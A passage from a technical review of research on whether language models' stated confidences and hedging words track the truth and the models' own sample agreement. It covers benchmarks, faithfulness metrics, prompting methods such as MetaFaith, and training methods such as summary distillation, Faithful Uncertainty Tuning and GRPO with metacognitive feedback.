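Meyer and colleagues conclude that attaching a confidence to every claim does not ensure that false claims get low confidences. They are right, and a reader who sees 83% on a false claim has little reason to look it up. But the result doesn't show overconfidence. The stated confidences on the 88 settled claims imply between seven and eight errors, and the model made five. If the twelve unsettled claims count as false, accuracy drops to 83%, and the model is overconfident unless it gave those twelve less than about 21% on average. A hundred claims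 from one model are not enough to tell which reading is right.

### Scores bunched near the top

Wu and colleagues tested more models on 100 very hard competition math problems. They treated each step of a solution as a claim, and GPT-5 judged the steps with access to the correct final answer. The table shows the models that were only prompted for confidence. Its two middle columns, calculated from the accuracy, show what each model would have scored if it had given every step the same confidence.

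| Model | Steps correct | Brier score if every step got 100% | Brier score if every step got the model's own accuracy | Actual Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-max | 88.9% | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.211 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.9% | 0.281 | 0.202 | 0.260 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.442 | 0.247 | 0.419 | 0.62 |

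Every model did slightly better than it would have by claiming certainty on every step, but worse than it would have by giving every step the same well-chosen confidence. Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro look well calibrated only because most of their steps are right. Wu and colleagues plotted accuracy against stated confidence and found the two nearly independent in these larger models. The AUROC values show some tendency for right steps to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but they pool steps from all problems, so part of that tendency may only reflect which problems are harder. The Qwen3-4B versions that Wu and colleagues trained for this task separated right from wrong steps better than any model in the table.

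The prompt may have made the bunching worse. Its worked example has nine steps, with confidences from 0.98 to 1, and models tend to copy what an example shows. An example in a prompt should therefore include some low confidences.

A histogram of the stated confidences shows bunching, and so does applying a threshold. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that flags every step with a stated confidence below 50% and asserts the rest. They measured how often the rule asserted a correct step or flagged an incorrect one. For all five models, this was within half a percentage point of the share of steps that were correct, so flagging made almost no difference.

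*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, covers newer models but not claims in long answers. Its questions ask for careful calculation, spatial reasoning, single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, and nearly all of its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

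Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidences, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. This is encouraging, but a quarter of the questions were unanswerable by design, and recognizing an unanswerable type of question is easier than finding the wrong date in a paragraph of plausible ones. Multiple-choice questions also have a known chance of being guessed correctly, while a claim in a biography doesn't.

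### Sensitivity to wording

Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same fixed trivia answers three times, with different wording. The first prompt asked how likely the answer was to be true, the second paraphrased the first, and the third asked how likely the answer was to be wrong, which they subtracted from one. The confidences moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. With a cutoff of 0.8 for accepting an answer, four to nine of the 99 decisions flipped (4.0% to 9.1%).

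No wording was best for both models. The rephrased request raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Part of Sonnet's change may be chance, because it ran with its provider's default randomness and might have given different numbers for an identical prompt. DeepSeek ran with randomness set to zero, so its changes are more likely to come from the wording. If the same rates held in long answers, which the study didn't test, two to five claims in an answer of fifty would change sides depending on how the request was phrased.

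SteerConf, a method from Zhou and colleagues (2025), uses this sensitivity. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), it asks for confidence under prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident and combines the answers. This multiplies the number of calls. A precaution that needs fewer calls is to choose one wording, test it on claims with known labels, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes, because a correction fitted to one wording may not hold for another.

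### Confidence that ignores the claim

A model can also give plausible confidence numbers that have little to do with the claims they follow. Meyer and colleagues cite Seo and colleagues (2025), who attribute part of models' overconfidence to stated confidence that does not depend on the answer the model has just given.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* looks for the cause in the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes as it writes. A weighted sum of these numbers, called a direction, can rise and fall with some property. The paper reports one direction that tracks quite accurately whether the model's answer is right, and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. On this account, the internal state contains information about whether the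 answer is right, but the model doesn't use it when it states its confidence, which would explain why better wording has only a limited effect.

The results of Kumaran and colleagues suggest that stated confidence carries some information of its own. They gave 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and had each rate its confidence in its own answers on the ten-phrase scale. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models had assigned to the answer options. But when the models could decline to answer, the ratings helped predict which questions they would decline, even after accounting for those probabilities. Both measures captured only part of what the researchers could read from the models' internal states.

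A developer can test a prompt for this fault by changing one detail in a claim and asking again. If "Obama was born in Honolulu" gets 97% and "Obama was born in Chicago" gets 95%, the number reflects how familiar the topic is, not whether the birthplace is correct.

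## Do hedging words track what is true and what the model believes?

Most chatbot users never ask for percentages, so the only signs of doubt they see are the hedges in the model's ordinary prose. The model adds these by default or because a developer's prompt tells it to be candid. In most tests, the hedges carry only a little information about whether a claim is true or how uncertain the model is.

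### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, and Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. The only instruction was to answer accurately and concisely. The questions covered trivia, school geography, clinical knowledge and common misconceptions, and two were about law. Each question also had a second version that omitted its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

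Two of the researchers marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so using hedges to detect wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. A hedge was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but unhedged answers were still wrong too often to be trusted just because they had no hedge. About one answer in six was hedged, so discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

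The incomplete questions test candour more fairly than hard trivia does, because a model needs no special knowledge to notice that "this chief" could be anyone. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the answers they gave to the rest, 52.0% were wrong, against 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet the models hedged their wrong answers about as often on incomplete questions (27.3%) as on complete ones (22.3%), and the difference could be chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions named the person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing.

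The figure of 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues scored wording on three levels, and the middle level included both plain statements and words such as "likely" and "generally". An answer that called something "likely" therefore counted as unhedged. Under a broader definition, more wrong answers would have counted as hedged, and perhaps more right ones too. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording scores, and they scored it again after rereading the definitions.

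In a second, more important correction, a review removed 247 clarification requests and refusals from the error counts. Both raters had counted many replies that only asked for clarification as wrong answers. Such replies often open with "I'm not sure which", so leaving them in would probably have overstated how well hedges mark errors.

The models also differed in how often they hedged wrong answers, with Gemma 4 31B at 39% and Nemotron 3 Super at about 18%. The study included no commercial models, and all five models tested ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

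Some of the unhedged wrong answers may still reflect what the models believed, especially answers to the misconception questions, which made up about a quarter of the set. Sadi and colleagues had planned to repeat their questions and check whether the answers agreed, but they did not run that test. Their results therefore show that the wording is a poor guide to the truth, but do not show how well it matches the models' own uncertainty.

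### Scoring a hedge against the model's samples

The standard measure for the second question comes from Yona and colleagues. They compare how likely a claim sounds from its wording, which they call its decisiveness, with its sample agreement:

> Faithfulness of an answer = 1 − average over its claims of |decisiveness − sample agreement|

Suppose a model writes "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think his memoir came out in 1993." All samples agree with the first claim, and half contradict the second. The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a gap of 0. The second has a decisiveness of 0.8, because of "I think", and a gap of 0.3. The answer's score is 1 minus the mean gap of 0.15, which is 0.85. Without "I think", the second gap would be 0.5 and the score 0.75. The measure also penalizes a hedge on a claim that every sample supports.

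A plain average of these scores would mostly reflect how sure a model is. A model that never hedges and whose samples agree 80% of the time would score 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by sample agreement and average the bands with equal weight, a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5.

In 2024, they applied this to three sizes of Google's Gemini and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions with short answers. When not asked to hedge, the models never did, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge where they were uncertain, most scores changed little. The best was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that includes many obscure ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered that score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's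 from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to sample agreement. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and plainly stated others that changed from sample to sample.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence, but this is too low. A model that uses the same wording for every answer, with decisiveness *d*, scores 1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) ÷ 2 if its answers are spread evenly across the ten confidence bands. The table shows this score for some common wordings.

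| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "I think" | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "It could be either" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Gemini Ultra's score of 0.70 is thus about what it would get by adding "probably" to every answer. A cMFG below 0.75 doesn't show that a model hedges in the right places, and anyone who reports the score should also report the correlation between decisiveness and sample agreement.

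The judge model's decisiveness scores are also rough. When Liu, Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 PopQA answers, the scores from the 2024 setup had a correlation of only 0.21 with how decisive people find those hedges. A new prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached a correlation of 0.67, and 0.68 on 800 texts of various lengths that people had rated directly. These correlations are high enough to compare models over many answers, but not to trust the score of a single claim.

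### One word, several levels of confidence

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its samples agreed about 90% of the time, a developer could read the word as meaning about 90% agreement. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in thirteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, on eleven datasets. The prompt asked for at most three sentences, with at most one hedge in each. For each answer, they drew twenty more samples and calculated the sample agreement of every sentence. A word's internal confidence on a dataset is the average agreement of the sentences that contain it. They kept only words that appeared at least ten times, and counted the lack of a hedge as a word.

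They then used these averages to predict the sample agreement of new sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its internal confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another, so its low error is weak evidence of how well it chose between them.

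The figures for Qwen3-32B show how much the meaning of a hedging word can shift. SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be difficult, HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains made-up information, TruthfulQA contains the misconception questions, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Word | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
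| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Agreement among samples is higher for "possibly" in science answers (0.86) than for "probably" in answers about obscure films (0.66). For most of these datasets, agreement depends less on the word than on the dataset. The exception is HaluEval, where agreement rises from 0.24 for the least confident of the four words to 0.67 for the most confident.

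The ranking of hedging words seemed more stable across datasets than their values, but most of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Between pairs of datasets, the rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without the unhedged sentences, these fell to 0.33 and 0.27. Two of the thirteen models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, kept correlations of about 0.8. For most of the others, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has.

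How often a hedge accompanies a correct answer also depends on the set of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often answers containing a given hedge were right, for seven models and seven sets of questions. When used as confidence estimates for new questions, these accuracies had an average calibration error of 8.2 points on the same set and 17.7 points on a different set. The rankings of hedges by accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.21 between sets.

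Liu, Zong and colleagues also asked the models for numerical confidence, which had an error of 16.6 points. Hedging words had a smaller error when the questions stayed similar, but the comparison favours them because each word's value was set using questions of the same kind, while the numbers were left uncorrected. Even hedges placed at random would do well on this test, because each would be assigned the model's overall accuracy.

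Stability within one task is therefore weak evidence that a word means something. Suppose a model is right on 95% of science questions and 55% of questions about obscure films. It could use "likely" in three ways:

- At random. Answers with "likely" are then right 95% of the time in science and 55% of the time on films.
- On the answers it is least sure of in each task. They might be right 85% of the time in science and 30% on films. The word separates better answers from worse ones within a task, but its value still shifts.
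- Only where it has about a 70% chance of being right. The word then means 70% in both tasks, and appears rarely in science and often on films.

All three ways look stable within a task, but only the third gives the word a fixed meaning. The measurements fit a mixture of the first two. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that the accuracy of answers with a given hedge tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole set, with an average correlation of 0.76. They suggest that models keep a steady preference for certain phrases while the questions stay similar, and that the preference changes when the questions do. Errors were also larger within sets that mix many subjects.

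Asking a model to hedge probably adds to the problem, because the model may then express uncertainty it doesn't have. When asked about fizzy drinks, Qwen3-32B called it "likely" that the gas is carbon dioxide, although its samples agreed completely. On easy tasks, such hedges raise the average agreement among samples for claims the model calls "likely".

### Prompts that describe self-awareness

Asking a model to express its uncertainty helps somewhat. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried four simple requests, such as asking directly for hedges or asking the model to express uncertainty as a person would. The sixteen models' average cMFG scores over the ten datasets were between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best request for each dataset. The wording of the request made little difference. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including step-by-step instructions,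 personas and promised rewards, raised a model's average by up to 0.08 more, but none worked for every model and dataset.

Their own method, MetaFaith, starts from metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A master prompt tells a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write instructions for the model that will answer the questions. These instructions follow one of three plans. The first asks for intermediate remarks in which the model reflects on its confidence. The second describes the model as an agent that is very good at sensing its own uncertainty. The third adds examples of hedging language to that description, and it worked best. A prompt of the third kind, invented for illustration, could read:

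> You have an accurate sense of when you know something and when you are guessing. Let your wording show it. State plainly what you are sure of, write "probably" where you have some doubt, and write "I'm not sure, but it may be" where you are close to guessing.

The developer puts this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. It needs no training, and one prompt serves all tasks. Averaged over the datasets, the third plan raised cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request and by up to 0.30 compared with no request, while accuracy stayed about the same. Twenty wordings of this plan gave nearly equal results. Human evaluators preferred the MetaFaith answers to answers from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

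Liu, Yona and colleagues tested whether the description of self-awareness mattered by removing it and keeping the rest of the prompt, including the examples of hedges. The table gives the cMFG scores on PopQA, with a range where the prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude gave different results.

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Self-awareness and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
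| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

They conclude that the description is crucial. It helps every model, but the prompts without it already achieve at least half of the gain, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model how to hedge.

None of these scores exceeds 0.75, which a model could reach by making every claim sound 50% likely. The gain could come from better-placed hedges or from more hedges everywhere. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to suspect the second. When they added a sentence about self-awareness to their own prompt and repeated the test with four models, the internal confidence behind different words became more alike in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these values, as a fraction of their average, fell from 0.29 to 0.13. The words were therefore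 less informative about the model's confidence, even though this type of prompt raises faithfulness scores when a judge reads the hedges as a person would.

A developer can check whether a prompt makes hedges match the model's beliefs by measuring, on a few hundred claims, how often the model hedges with and without the prompt. If the prompt increases hedging as much on claims that all samples support as on those on which samples disagree, it has only made the model sound less sure. Training on sample agreement has the same aim but does not rely on a prompt.

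### From short answers to long ones

All these findings come from short answers. Sadi and colleagues asked for concise answers, and Yona and colleagues for at most one sentence. Liu and Cohan's answers had up to three sentences, and Liu, Yona and colleagues capped the output at 250 tokens, which is a paragraph or two. Liu and Cohan warn that hedging words alone may not capture the confidence of a longer text, as do Liu, Zong and colleagues.

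The meaning of hedging words probably shifts in long answers too, and may even shift within a single answer. A biography of Obama contains claims that nearly every sample would repeat, such as his profession, and details that vary between samples, such as the year of a memoir, so in this respect it resembles a mixture of SciQ and PopQA. If so, the errors across datasets, up to 0.29, are a better guide to long answers than the smaller errors within one dataset, and a conversion table fitted to short trivia answers shouldn't be used on biographies until it has been tested on them.

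It is harder to predict how often a model will hedge by default. A model asked for a single date has to give it, decline or ask a question back, but in a biography it can leave the date out. Long answers could therefore contain fewer hedges than short ones and still be more accurate, because the model has left out doubtful claims, and a count of hedges would miss those omissions.

In long answers, the faithfulness score can also hide an overconfident claim, because it averages over claims. If nine claims have no gap and a tenth is stated as certain when half the samples contradict it, the answer still scores 0.95. Omissions also distort the score, because Liu, Yona and colleagues give them half credit. If four of twenty samples mention that Obama taught in Chicago and the other sixteen leave it out, the agreement is (4 + 8) ÷ 20 = 0.6, although no sample disagrees. Stating this fact without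 a hedge then looks overconfident by 0.4. Asking about each claim separately helps, because every sample then has to address it.

A hedge can also cover several claims at once, like a confidence score for a whole sentence. In "I think he taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago from 1992 to 2004", the doubt could be about what he taught, where he taught or either date. Writing "from 1992 to, I think, 2004" shows the reader that the end date is the part to check.

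## Training on how often the model's own samples agree

Repeated answers show a model's uncertainty more directly than its hedges do, but comparing them is slow. For long answers, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a common procedure in which the model checks every claim against each additional answer it samples. If a biography has ten claims and the model writes twenty more biographies, it must make 200 checks.

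Developers can measure the agreement between a model's samples just once, on a set of training questions, and write the resulting confidences into example answers. They then fine-tune the model on these examples so that it states a similar confidence while writing a single answer. Nobody has to check facts, because the labels measure how consistently the model answers, but this also means they suit only that model. If a large model's samples all give Honolulu and a small model's samples vary, examples made from the large model would teach the small one to overstate its confidence.

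### Merging the samples into one text

Band and colleagues call their version summary distillation. It has four steps:

1. A language model turns each of 10,000 trivia questions into a request for a paragraph on the question's topic.
2. Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs for each request. Its prompt contains eight example paragraphs, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked against Wikipedia.
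3. Claude 2 merges the eight paragraphs into one. It sets the confidence of each claim by how many of the eight contain it, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes in words.
4. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 7B on the requests and the merged paragraphs.

Suppose a developer draws twenty biographies of Obama instead of eight. All twenty call him a politician. Eighteen say that he was born in Honolulu and two say Chicago. Nine date his memoir to 1995, eight to 1993 and three to 1996. The merged text could read:

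> Barack Obama is an American politician. I am 90% sure that he was born in Honolulu, though there is a small chance that it was Chicago. His memoir *Dreams from My Father* came out in 1995 (45%) or 1993 (40%).

The merging model must also handle claims that few samples contain. If three of twenty biographies mention that Obama taught law and the rest don't discuss his early career, the claim has a frequency of 15%, although none of them contradicts it. A model that goes by frequency alone would hedge the claim heavily or drop it.

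The labels are noisy as well. If the model names Honolulu 90% of the time, it will name Honolulu in all eight samples in 43% of cases, and the merged text will present the birthplace as certain. With twenty samples, this happens in 12% of cases. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples averages out much of this noise, but not a consistent bias. Band and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If the model chooses between Honolulu at 90% and Chicago at 10%, it writes Honolulu about 96% of the time at this setting, so agreement overstates its confidence.

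The distilled model keeps most of what the merged texts contain. On trivia, a reader's forecasts had an ECE of 0.11 when based on the merged paragraphs, 0.17 when based on the distilled model's paragraphs, and 0.38 when based on ordinary paragraphs.

### Hedging each sample instead

In October 2025, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. The method trains a model on its own sampled answers, with only hedges added. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, and every answer could become a training example. For each one, they computed the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it and converted that share into a phrase. The phrase is "certain" above 90%, "very likely" from 80% to 90%, and so on down to "impossible" at 10% or below. Another model, Mistral 12B,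 then worked the phrase into the answer. In a variant that took less compute, a template added a sentence such as "It is very likely."

For the twenty answers about Obama's birthplace, the method would compare each Honolulu answer with the nineteen others, seventeen of which agree with it. That is 89%, so the training example reads "It is very likely that Obama was born in Honolulu." Each Chicago answer agrees with only one of the nineteen others, or 5%, so its training example reads "It is impossible that Obama was born in Chicago." The method leaves each answer out of its own count because an answer always agrees with itself.

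Honolulu still outnumbers Chicago by eighteen to two in these examples. A model that reproduced them perfectly would name each city as often as before and would only add the hedge. To put this formally, let *f*(*y*) be the hedged version of an answer *y*, and let *n*(*y*) be what the answer asserts once any hedge has been removed:

> *n*(*f*(*y*)) = *n*(*y*), so each assertion is exactly as probable among the hedged answers as among the original ones

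Summary distillation would change the model's answers, since it would replace all twenty with one text that favours Honolulu. This matters because the labels come from the untrained model, so if training changes the answers, the labels no longer describe the model.

The formal argument covers the training data, not the trained model. Eikema and colleagues also balanced the examples across ten bands of confidence, which can disturb the eighteen-to-two ratio. They therefore tested the trained model by drawing twenty answers per question before and after training, grouping them by meaning and comparing how often each group occurred. The frequencies differed about as much as they did between two sets of answers from the untrained model. This check is rough, because the automatic grouping matched a manual one only moderately (an adjusted Rand index of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is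 chance). Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points on three sets of questions. It fell much further when Liu, Caciularu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, from an average of 55% to 38% over ten datasets, although Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 31%.

The table shows the faithfulness scores (cMFG) that Eikema and colleagues measured on PopQA.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges | Trained, hedge within the answer | Trained, hedge as an extra sentence |
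|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, where the 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge within the answer. However, uniform hedging can reach 0.75 on this measure, so these scores are weak evidence. The hedges are stronger evidence, because the 13B model used the whole scale. It called 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible" and 2% "certain", and only about 22% of its answers were right. Compared with the untrained model, it lost the most faithfulness on questions where its samples agreed but its hedges made the answers sound too doubtful.

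The hedges for low confidence produce odd answers. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This is faithful to the model's low confidence, but a person would say "I don't know, perhaps Bryan Elsley".

The experiments cover only short answers to factual questions. At least 98% of the answers contained a single claim, so Eikema and colleagues skipped the step that splits an answer into claims. The rule of counting samples that don't contradict a claim would also work poorly for a biography. A detail that three samples mention and seventeen omit would get the label "certain", whereas a frequency count would rate it too low. Eikema and colleagues expect long answers to need careful work on how to split claims and place hedges.

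### Rewarding faithful numbers

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (June 2026) train with GRPO instead of example answers. The model writes an answer with a confidence after each sentence, and the reward depends on how closely the confidences match sample agreement, whether the answer is correct, whether the confidences are calibrated to the facts, and whether the format is right. The reward includes correctness and factual calibration so that training doesn't improve the match with sample agreement at their expense.

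The new element is metacognitive feedback, an extra signal for how well the model judges its own performance. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidences are faithful. The actual share is the fraction of sentences whose confidence lies within a fixed tolerance of their sample agreement. The two shares give a score:

> *Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the method multiplies the excess by 1 + *Z*. For example, if four of an answer's five confidences are within the tolerance, the actual share is 0.8. If the model predicted a share of 0.9, *Z* is 0.99, and an excess of 0.2 counts as 0.40. If it predicted 0.3, *Z* is 0.75, and the same excess counts as 0.35. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, however accurate the model's prediction.

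The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 to use the format, then trained them on 2,000 PopQA questions. The table gives averages over ten datasets for the two 8B models. Faithfulness is measured with a revised version of cMFG that corrects a bias against models whose sample agreement covers a narrow range, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

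| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
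| The same, with numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Even with MetaFaith prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback beats standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That gain is for Qwen3-8B, which standard reinforcement learning left slightly less faithful than before. On Llama the gain is 9%. The multiplier also gives faithfulness up to twice its usual weight in the best answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from self-judgment and how much from the heavier weight.

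The choice of training questions mattered too. The researchers asked each model how well its hedges matched its confidence on each candidate question, then took half of the 2,000 training questions from the top of that ranking and half from the bottom. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness was 0.76 instead of 0.83, and its accuracy was 23%. The method needs close monitoring because the choice of questions can cut a model's accuracy by more than half.

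In a separate step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the numbers as hedges that suit the reader and the subject, so a developer can change the style without retraining the model. Human evaluators preferred these texts to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. The older method tends to repeat phrases and sentence patterns, most noticeably in long answers. The ten datasets include mathematics problems with solutions many sentences long, but no biographies, so the method is untested on the kind of prose that most needs hedging.

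### When every sample repeats the same error

If every sample repeats an error, none of these methods can learn from sample agreement that it is an error. Meyer and colleagues also drew three further answers to each of their 99 trivia questions. All three supported the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These numbers are small, but they fit the larger study of self-consistent errors by Tan and colleagues.

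Training on agreement can make such an error harder to notice. If all twenty biographies date the memoir to 1993, summary distillation produces an example that states 1993 with full confidence, and the model learns to do the same. Before the training, the model might have given the date a lower confidence when asked. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, while agreement reached only 0.77 and 0.79. Agreement was at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four levels of it. Still, training either model to state its sample agreement would probably replace a better signal with a worse one. The case for this training is stronger for small models such as Llama 3 8B, whose prompted confidence ranked sentences far worse than a sampling method did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

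Eikema and colleagues accept the objection. They leave correctness to the model's earlier training and intend their method only to express whatever uncertainty the model has. They list confident errors among its limitations. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't help a reader who was given the wrong date.

Checking the samples against known answers is a more direct remedy. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the training confidence by how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Ten identical wrong answers therefore get 5%, whereas scoring by agreement would give them the top score. In the planned experiment, Cacioli trained only on questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Nearly all of these examples had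 high confidence, and the model learned to state high confidence everywhere. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77, better than the 0.70 he got from the model's word probabilities. But the model had learned to state only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and 22% of those it rated 5%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. The result comes from one small model and an unplanned analysis, so it shows that training on labels from known answers can work, but not how well.

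A third remedy is to combine agreement with another signal. Meyer and colleagues averaged agreement with stated confidence and found no reliable gain. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, and either change could be due to chance. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues instead train with a reward that combines agreement with correctness, so a unanimous wrong answer loses reward even if its confidence is faithful. This requires questions with known answers, and it pushes the model to change its answers as well as its confidence.

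### Signs that the training has gone wrong

A model may copy hedges as a style, using them about as often as the training examples do but not on the claims that need them. Cacioli's control experiment is a good test for this. He trained a second copy of the model on the same examples, but with the confidences shuffled among them. This copy learned its training examples equally well, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.50, which is chance level. The copy trained on the unshuffled confidences scored 0.77, so its score couldn't have come from learning the format.

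Merged text can also lose detail. Twenty samples may give different years for a memoir but all support "in the mid-1990s", so a merging model can write that with high confidence and drop the exact dates. Band and colleagues print two biographies of the racing car designer Rory Byrne. One, from a model trained for factual accuracy, contains five exact years. The other, from their own model, which started from summary distillation, contains none and leaves open whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Some of the missing years may have been wrong, but calibration scores don't measure omissions, whether the missing detail was right or wrong. A developer can count the names, dates and numbers per answer before and after training, and check how many of the lost ones were correct.

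Finally, later training can make the confidences outdated. If it teaches the model that the memoir came out in 1995, all the model's samples may give that year while it still writes "45%". Cacioli's second experiment suggests that fine-tuning on the confidences can itself cause a mismatch, since accuracy dropped seven points and the labels described the model before the drop. GRPO reduces this problem while it runs because it draws new answers from the current model at every step, but it can't prevent changes that come later. After any further training, the developer should draw new samples for a few hundred claims and compare their agreement with the confidence the model now states. If the two no longer match, the training examples need new labels from the current model.

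## Training on fact-checked claims rewritten with hedges

Training on sample agreement doesn't correct an error that every sample repeats. A fact-checker can catch such errors, and another model can then rewrite each rejected claim as an admission of doubt to produce training text. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ACL conference in 2025, describes a training method of this kind for long answers.

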